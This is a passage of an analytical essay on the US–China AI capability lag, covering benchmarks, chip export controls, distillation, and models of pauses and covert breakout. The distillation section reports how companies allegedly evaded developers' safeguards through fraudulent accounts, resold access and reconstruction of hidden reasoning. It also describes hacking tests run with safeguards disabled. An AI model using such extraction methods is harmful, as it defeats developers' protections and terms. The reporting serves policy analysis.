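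Many of the newest estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI considers this gap similar to the one between Chinese and American models because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

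| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| The Decoder, citing AISI | Open and closed models | Before Kimi K3's release in July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
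| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The shorter figures for 2026 suggest that China has gained some ground, since AISI's estimate had been six to ten months at the start of 2025. But only the first two rows compare the countries directly, and CAISI found no narrowing and put the usual American lead at roughly eight months.

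### Why 2.7 percent sounds so much smaller

Stanford HAI reported in the AI Index that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026. The figure is based on votes on the website Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. A formula like the one used to rank chess players turns the votes into ratings. Anthropic's model was rated 1,503, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), so the best Chinese model was about 40 points lower.

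Under the chess rating formula, a model that leads by d points wins a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 40-point lead means winning 56 percent of votes. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023 GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead means winning 85 percent of votes, so the gap in user preference has shrunk a great deal. But expressing the lead as a percentage of the ratings is nearly meaningless, because their zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the American lead would fall to 1.6 percent without changing any model's chance of winning a vote.

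Votes are also a poor test of the hardest work. Most users can tell which of two web pages looks better but not which of two long proofs is correct. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came first in Arena's voting on front-end code, the part of a program that users see. It scored 1,679, compared with 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90 (The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*).

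How much a lag in months matters depends on the speed of progress. Mozilla's figures imply that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lead means handling tasks 1.74 times as long. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months, which would raise the ratio to 2.1. If AI speeds up AI research, China could stay four months behind while the gap between the two countries' capabilities keeps growing.

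### DeepSeek V4, Kimi and Qwen in detail

CAISI's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests matters. By DeepSeek's published results, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both findings can be right because the gap varies by test. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96, and on one mathematics contest V4 Pro scored 96 and GPT-5.5 scored 99. But V4 Pro trailed by 44 to 78 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, by 46 to 79 on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, and by 32 to 71 on hacking challenges. On the combined scale, GPT-5.5 led by 460 points, which means it would solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

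Chinese models may trail by less on public tests than on private ones because developers tune their models to famous benchmarks, or because the questions leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. American companies can train for public tests too, so tuning explains the difference only if Chinese companies do it more or gain more from it. Another reason is that the older public tests are too easy. When two models both score above 95 percent on a mathematics contest, their scores don't show which is better at mathematics.

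CAISI also has an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick's department also runs the chip controls. But in 2026 CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a result in DeepSeek's favour: the model cost less than its closest American rival on five of seven tests. The eight-month estimate is worth taking seriously, though two fifths of its weight goes to hacking and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek did worst.

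Kimi K3 caused more alarm in the United States than V4 Pro had. Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of a 6- to 12-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3 scored 57 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* later gave the same Kimi model 44 points, seven fewer than Claude Opus 5. Kimi's score fell because the company had replaced some of the tests. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that scores from different versions of the index reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* deals with this by scoring each period on its own benchmarks, with the best result set to 100. By that method, open models had nearly caught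 up with GPT-4o by December 2024.

*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found a much larger gap in hacking. The testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the tests compared the models' abilities rather than what the public could get from them. Kimi's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. *On Kimi K3* (Mowshowitz) noted that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend. Kimi K3 was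 therefore roughly what one would have expected from China that summer, and people were surprised partly because of which tests they looked at first.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in early November. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's comparison of the model with three American ones: Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

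| Test | Kind of work | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best of the three American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | Questions about office documents | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard expert questions | 39.4 | 65.8 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work at the command line | 38.1 | 68.1 |
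| Program Bench | Writing software | 31.5 | 65.0 |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting software flaws | 20.7 | 42.4 |

Moonshot had an incentive to present its own model favorably, so the poor results are more informative than the good ones. The company's figures show China level with the United States in office work and some kinds of programming, but far behind in difficult science and hacking. Arena also ranks models on their work as agents, using more than 17,500 real sessions. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and 13th overall in that ranking.

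Alibaba followed in November with Qwen4-Max. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports the company's claim that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding. This is also a developer's own comparison, in the field where Chinese models do best. Alibaba did not release the weights. If other Chinese companies also withhold their weights, the gap between open and closed models will no longer be a good proxy for the gap between the countries, and will overstate how far China trails.

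Unreleased models bias the figures in the opposite direction. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it nearly four months later. Counting from the announcement would lengthen the eight-month lag in the Qwen3-Max example to almost twelve, although OpenAI changed the model in between. ChinaTalk finds evidence that Chinese companies tend to release models quickly, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best ones for months, so it adds two months to the American lead. The two-month adjustment is a personal estimate, but the lead inside the laboratories is probably longer than the public one. The internal lead is the one that matters if the danger comes from companies using their own models to do AI research.

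### Chips and the export controls

Chinese models probably trail mainly because their developers have less compute. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with more compute can train larger models and test more ideas before choosing one.

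Chinese companies raise much less money, which explains part of this difference. American export controls explain the rest. The US government has changed these controls repeatedly since October 2022, and Nvidia, whose chips most developers prefer, has redesigned its products to comply.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Sellers need a licence for advanced chip-making tools and for chips that both calculate and exchange data very fast | Nvidia slowed the data links of its best chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800 |
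| October 2023 | The limits depend on computing power, whatever the speed of the links, and cover more countries | Nvidia lost the A800 and H800 trade and designed the H20, with about a seventh of the computing speed of its H100 |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to the fast memory that AI chips need | Chinese chip makers fell back on stockpiles |
| January 2025 | Joe Biden's "diffusion rule" limits chip sales to most of the world | Donald Trump withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply |
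| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Trump relented in July and in August asked for 15 percent of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged purchases |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200 to approved customers, for a 25 percent cut | The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2026, and Beijing again restricted purchases |

Chinese companies also get around the controls. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, because the rules cover the sale of hardware but not its remote use. The House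 of Representatives voted in January 2026 to close this gap, and later that year ChinaTalk wrote that Chinese companies might soon lose their rented compute.

Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 and H200 shows that it is willing to give up some compute now so that its own chip makers have customers. The specifications of Chinese chips have improved quickly, but in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI finds the chips' software unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

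It is hard to say how much of the lag the controls cause. They began only weeks before ChatGPT came out, so there is no earlier period of comparable models for comparison. The controls probably keep the compute gap wide, but the lag in released models has not grown steadily since they began. On Epoch AI's index, it was longest in the spring of 2024, when many Chinese companies still had chips they had bought legally.

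### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted mathematics and programming problems, a program checked the answers, and training reinforced the approaches that led to correct ones. OpenAI had shown the first reasoning model only four months earlier and had not explained how it worked. Stanford HAI found that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025.

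A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Many investors had read that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million and concluded that expensive chips might no longer matter. DeepSeek had reached that figure by multiplying the 2.8 million chip-hours used in the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

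R1 showed that a company could build a strong model with modest compute. In Epoch AI's data, it took about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored almost 14 points higher. xAI's Grok 3, an American model released a month later, scored slightly lower than R1 with nearly 90 times the compute, although that version did not use long reasoning. For a time, methods evidently mattered as much as chips, and a Chinese team was among the first to learn how to train models to reason at length.

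But R1 did not show that the controls had failed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the 2022 rules and that Washington banned a year later. R1 is therefore evidence of a loophole in the first version of the controls and shows little about the stricter version. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. American companies could also read DeepSeek's paper and apply the same methods with more compute. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, whom ChinaTalk cites, sees little reason to expect companies short of compute to find better methods faster than companies with plenty. By December 2025 no Chinese model had surpassed o3, which OpenAI released less than three months after R1.

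### Distillation

A company can make up for some missing compute by opening accounts with the developer of a better model, sending it large numbers of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. DeepSeek's R1 paper contains one of the clearest public tests of how well this kind of training works. Alibaba's Qwen-32B, a smaller model than R1, scored 47 percent on a mathematics contest when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone, and 73 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's answers, using a set of about 800,000 examples.

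Companies routinely distil their own models, training new ones on the outputs of existing ones, and DeepSeek's licence lets anyone do this with R1. American companies' terms of service forbid competitors from doing it with their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar conduct the same month. According to ChinaTalk, a campaign by Alibaba that came to light in September involved 151 million exchanges, concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. ChinaTalk also reported that Xiaomi collected its customers' coding sessions with American models.

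These numbers are large compared with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used in 2025. Alibaba's campaign was nearly 190 times that size, though DeepSeek's own campaign was less than a fifth of the 800,000. The numbers don't measure how much each company learned, because an exchange may be a one-line question or an hour of programming. Outsiders also can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic, which wants stricter chip controls, benefits if people believe that Chinese progress is stolen.

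The American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that distillation contributed a relatively small amount at most and credits Moonshot's skill in scaling up known methods. Mowshowitz believes Moonshot did copy from Claude, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". According to The Decoder, the poor hacking results support the accusation. These results don't settle the matter. American companies try to block requests for help with hacking, which leaves less to copy, but a model that is simply weaker at difficult work, as the FrontierMath scores suggest, would also do poorly at hacking.

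American companies have made their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect accounts that appear to be extracting training data. Anthropic estimates from early evidence that this has cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now do so in less than 1 percent.

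The measures have limits. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign servers, and some of them also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Programming is especially hard to protect because an AI agent that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer has to reveal each step to that customer, and a competitor can run the code to check whether the steps worked. This may help explain why Chinese models do so well at coding.

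The Chinese response has partly been to deny the accusations. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that an April 2026 White House accusation of industrial-scale distillation was baseless and that China takes intellectual property seriously. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company wrote that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 might have learned indirectly. That is plausible, since such text was widespread online by 2024, but it doesn't address the later accusations about Claude.

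Distillation is only one way a follower benefits from the leader. According to ChinaTalk, a Chinese company can also buy specialised training data months after an American company did, for a fraction of the price. Such savings help explain how companies with a sixteenth of the compute can stay within a few months of the frontier.

### The forecast of 2017

Eric Schmidt forecast that China might catch up with the United States in about five years, which meant around late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later, and Chinese models took another 14 months to surpass GPT-4. Four years after Schmidt's date, China is still behind on every broad measure of capability, although it has briefly led on narrower ones such as votes on front-end code.

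Schmidt predicted China's speed much more accurately than the date. Chinese models were more than a year behind in early 2024 and well under a year behind in 2026, despite export controls imposed after he spoke. The second premise of the overtaking argument is therefore sound for public models. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a six-month American halt would erase most or all of the lead. But they might slow down, because much of their speed comes from learning from American advances. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be about twice as long without those advances.

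## Estimates of what an American slowdown would do to China's progress

The lag is a backward-looking measure. scaling01 contrasts it with the forward-looking gap, the time the follower still needs to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if the follower covers the remaining distance as fast as the leader did, which people who use the overtaking argument usually assume. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." But if China gets much of its speed from American work, it would slow down when the United States did. In 2026 several researchers tried to calculate by how much.

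### What sixteen times the compute is worth

ChinaTalk considers an estimate by the Institute for Progress the best work so far on how much China depends on American advances. The institute calculated from past growth in capability with compute that the top American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute should alone put them about 13 months ahead. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, it then estimated that Chinese companies recover half of this lead through distillation. The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to the seven months that Epoch AI measured.

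A 16-fold difference in compute is four doublings, so under this estimate each doubling is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. If that rate holds at other ratios, and distillation always closes half of the lead, one can roughly calculate where the lead would settle after a change in compute.

| American compute advantage | Lead before distillation | Lead after distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 times (China loses its rented and smuggled chips) | 15.8 months | 7.9 months |
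| 16 times (now) | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times (American laboratories halve their research compute) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 1.6 times (they cut it by nine tenths) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The top row uses the institute's figures for China's compute supply, as reported in the Hindustan Times article *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Remote access provides nearly a quarter of that supply, and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

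By this arithmetic, American laboratories would lose only a quarter of their lead if they gave up half of their research compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps only 1 to 2 percent. If that meant 2 percent less compute, the lead after distillation would shrink by about a day and a half. A 90 percent cut in compute, however, would eliminate most of the lead.

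Distillation has become more useful to followers because American companies now spend more than half of their training compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These methods find solutions by trial and error, which is expensive, whereas a Chinese company can train directly on the resulting solutions. The article compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

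ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one form of diffusion, meaning any progress a follower gets from the leader's work. Some diffusion requires no access to American models. Epoch AI points out that once a laboratory shows that something can be done, others devote a lot of effort to doing it too. A small team of academics nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source in China who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

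But Chinese companies also do a good deal of their own development, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation does not fully explain their progress. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has forbidden its AI division to distil other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that a company copying Claude could keep closing the gap with the leader but could hardly overtake it. ByteDance may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

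### Limits on research and delays before release

In December 2026 ChinaTalk used these estimates to assess two policies. One would restrict what goes into new models, for example by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under this policy, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a laboratory loses less ground than the cut in its compute suggests. China is also short of chips. The conclusion is more reliable for limits on compute than for limits on automated research. If AI is multiplying researchers' output, a country that forbids automated research could lose more ground than a table based on past progress shows.

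Under the other policy, companies would keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer to test them. Suppose diffusion puts China six months further along than it would otherwise be, and American companies delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for anything new to copy, so the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it. Published comparisons could show the lead shrinking, because they date models by public release. The policy would not slow AI that builds its successor inside a company, and it would not stop theft or gossip between researchers.

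ChinaTalk concludes from these results that the United States could regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China. American companies would lose revenue, but not all of it would go to Chinese competitors. The argument is good for moderate rules, but it doesn't extend to a long halt, during which China could erase any lead the United States had.

### What happened when China lost access

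Events in late 2026 partly tested how much Chinese companies depend on American models and chips. American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation at some cost to themselves; Anthropic may give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule extended chip controls to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), operators that already serve such customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

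Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that better defences against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. These sources were anonymous, but Tencent's president, Martin Lau, publicly told analysts that the company's model training would slow.

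Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that restricting chips and blocking distillation affect different stages of AI development. Pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities, requires huge amounts of compute. Post-training refines those abilities for particular tasks, and a company can use American models' answers to do it. Blocking distillation therefore starts to delay updates fairly soon, while a shortage of chips delays the next generation of models.

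In an American slowdown, Chinese companies would keep their rented chips and lose only new models to copy. The delay of GLM-5.5 is therefore more relevant evidence than Moonshot's forecast, and it supports the view that a follower with less to copy moves more slowly. Such a follower can still make progress, however. While GLM-5.5 was late, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which was built on an older model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). Zhipu said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large.

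### Gan's follower equation

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns the idea into a mathematical model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a follower's speed is its own research plus a fixed fraction of its distance from the leader:

follower's speed = a + δ(F − B)

Here F is the leader's capability and B the follower's, a is what the follower gains each month from its own research, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, F stays put while B rises. The gap shrinks, there is less to learn, and the follower slows towards the speed of its own research. With a gap of G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

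T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose the gap is six points and the follower gains one point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so when the gap is three points it adds only 0.4 a month, and the follower gains 0.6 in total. Closing the first half of the gap takes about four months and the second half about eight, compared with six months for the whole gap at the initial speed.

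Gan's full version also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that better models speed up research. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind, draws 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs no diffusion and catches up in 4.4 months. This is shorter than its initial lag because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

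The 12 months, however, are an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group estimated that the American lead was four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch a halted United States. Gan then solved for the amount of diffusion that would be consistent with both estimates. In the simpler equation, diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, and 58 percent if it were eight. Because the 81 percent was calculated from these estimates rather than measured, the model can't confirm that China would need a year.

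Gan's follower does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which by Gan's formula corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to 1 would give China about 6 percent of American compute and, by the same formula, a quarter of the speed. In one of Gan's variants, the follower works at a similar speed, 27 percent of the leader's, and catches up in 9.1 months. This rough comparison suggests that China would take about nine months rather than twelve to catch up with a halted United States, which is still longer than the lag.

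A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. In the simple equation, the follower never overtakes a leader that progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's main example, the leader needs less than 1 percent of its compute to do this, whereas at full speed it uses half. If it uses 0.5 percent, and puts a quarter of its compute into safety, it falls behind after about 20 months.

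### Proposals for pacing alone

A week after the employees' statement of July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways the US government could slow American AI companies.

- Pause work on more capable models, for instance by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- Reserve minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results companies must publish.
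- Allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- Have independent assessors with access to the companies estimate the risk each one creates, and cap it at perhaps 1 percent a month.

The forecasters gave several answers to the objection that China would win. They said China might copy the rules because it also wants AI to be safe. If it did not, the United States could give up part of its lead and speed up again before losing the rest. They added that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so China might steal a very powerful system soon after an American company built it. If the companies slowed down while improving their security, they might have a larger real lead later, when it would matter more.

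Gan tested similar rules, assuming that China keeps racing. The simulation covers the takeoff period, which begins when AI can do all the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country's AI. The left-hand figures apply if the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI, and the right-hand figures apply if it can't.

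| American policy while China races | First to finish ends the danger | Danger lasts until both finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% | 97% |
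| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |

The cap on risk reduces the danger from American AI alone from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the rule on older models reduces it to 68 percent. But both slow American companies mostly near the end of the period, when models are most dangerous, and by then China can catch up with models that are just as powerful and less safe. With the cap, China's AI accounts for 47 percentage points of the total risk, up from 13. A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly over the period.

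This contradicts the AI Futures Project's ranking of four options. Its forecasters think a well-run risk cap would be best because it slows companies late, when there are smarter AIs to help with safety, though they concede that more time at lower levels of capability may be better if China can easily steal or copy American models. A late slowdown provides the most valuable months if American AI is the main danger, as the forecasters' example assumes, but if China is close behind and careless, it could use those months to build something equally dangerous.

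All these percentages rest on invented risks, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for the United States at full speed. Gan also assumes that China learns about safety at half the American rate. The gap between the two columns is more useful, because it shows that a pause with safety research looks excellent if the winner can protect everyone and nearly useless if it can't. People who prefer a lead to an agreement therefore have to explain how the leader would stop a careless follower from finishing later.

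### Plan A and the limits of a shared pause

The AI Futures Project would prefer both countries to slow down. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", which the group offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is as capable as top human experts, and restart in 2040. Had they not acted, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. The group rejects a permanent pause. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that such a pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and that the risk of a secret project would grow the longer it lasted.

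Other proposals set no date for a restart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would stop countries from building superintelligence until they could do so safely. The paper says such an agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but defends it on the grounds that a race would be more dangerous.

Gan asks how long a shared pause could last if either country might secretly resume work. The gap between them stays the same because both have stopped capability research, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme runs faster the later it starts. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. Gan calls the time the leader has to discover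 the programme and respond the response window.

Gan models the agreement as a game to find out when the window for catching a cheat becomes too short. Each country gets 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if they race. If a cheat is caught in time, both countries race. A country therefore stops gaining from cheating once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent. If the window is halved, inspectors must detect cheating at twice the rate to reach 32 percent, which costs twice as much. Each country gains 1.5 points by complying instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that on inspections. At the price Gan assumes, inspections cost 1.5 points when the window is 6.89 months long.

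The countries can sustain the agreement until 18.9 months into the pause. If they also agree to do equal amounts of safety research, and can check this, the agreement becomes more valuable to both and they can sustain it until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts at least until month 31.8. By then, less than five months of the example's three-year pause remain, which is too little time for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If the leader takes two months to restart its own programme, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9, and a follower with research as fast as the 16-to-1 compute ratio suggests would bring it down to roughly eight.

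Gan's dates depend on points that nobody can measure. The standard for deterrence is also low, since a country that cheats at the threshold still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. A government that feared permanent defeat would want much better odds and would have to make sacrifices to get them. Gan also replaced the game's assumed risks with the far higher ones from the takeoff simulation. Under those risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart deters nobody. Safety research gradually makes the threat believable, but the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

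The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. The ability to break out can grow while the visible lead stays the same, and Plan A's pause is to last five years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a worse version, in which unused chips and forbidden software techniques pile up until a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week. In that case, a response window measured in months would not help. The AI Futures Project recognises the danger and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the spare chips.

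Terms that attract one government to a deal may repel the other. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

### Chips, blocked copying and automated research

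Chinese chip production could change all these estimates, so a country planning a long pause has to allow for the chips its rival will have by the end of it. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun to produce HBM3, a type of fast memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on its processors. Paul Triolo, now at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If China halved the American advantage to 8 to 1, the American lead would be just under five months by the Institute for Progress's arithmetic, even without an American slowdown.

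Successfully blocking distillation would weaken the second premise of the overtaking argument, that China is close behind, but strengthen the third, that it would keep advancing. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, which gives the United States more room to pause. But whatever speed China kept after losing access to American work would not depend on that work, so an American halt would not reduce it. In the model, a follower with no diffusion catches a halted leader in six months if it is still only six months behind.

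The Institute for Progress says the government could double the US lead by the end of 2027 with powers it already has, but a longer lead might not persuade Washington to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Judging from the policies they favoured, they wanted as large a lead as possible.

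Automated research would make each month of lead more valuable. In Gan's simulation, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance between automated engineering and superhuman science, and about 3 months to cover the second. When the leader reached superhuman science, a rival six months behind would have covered less than half the distance. A government would be reluctant to give up such an advantage, but most of the risk in Gan's model also falls in the last few months. In the main example, a 12-month American halt with safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, but it uses up the whole lead. To keep some of its lead over China, a government would have to restart earlier.

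## What game theory says about racing and restraint

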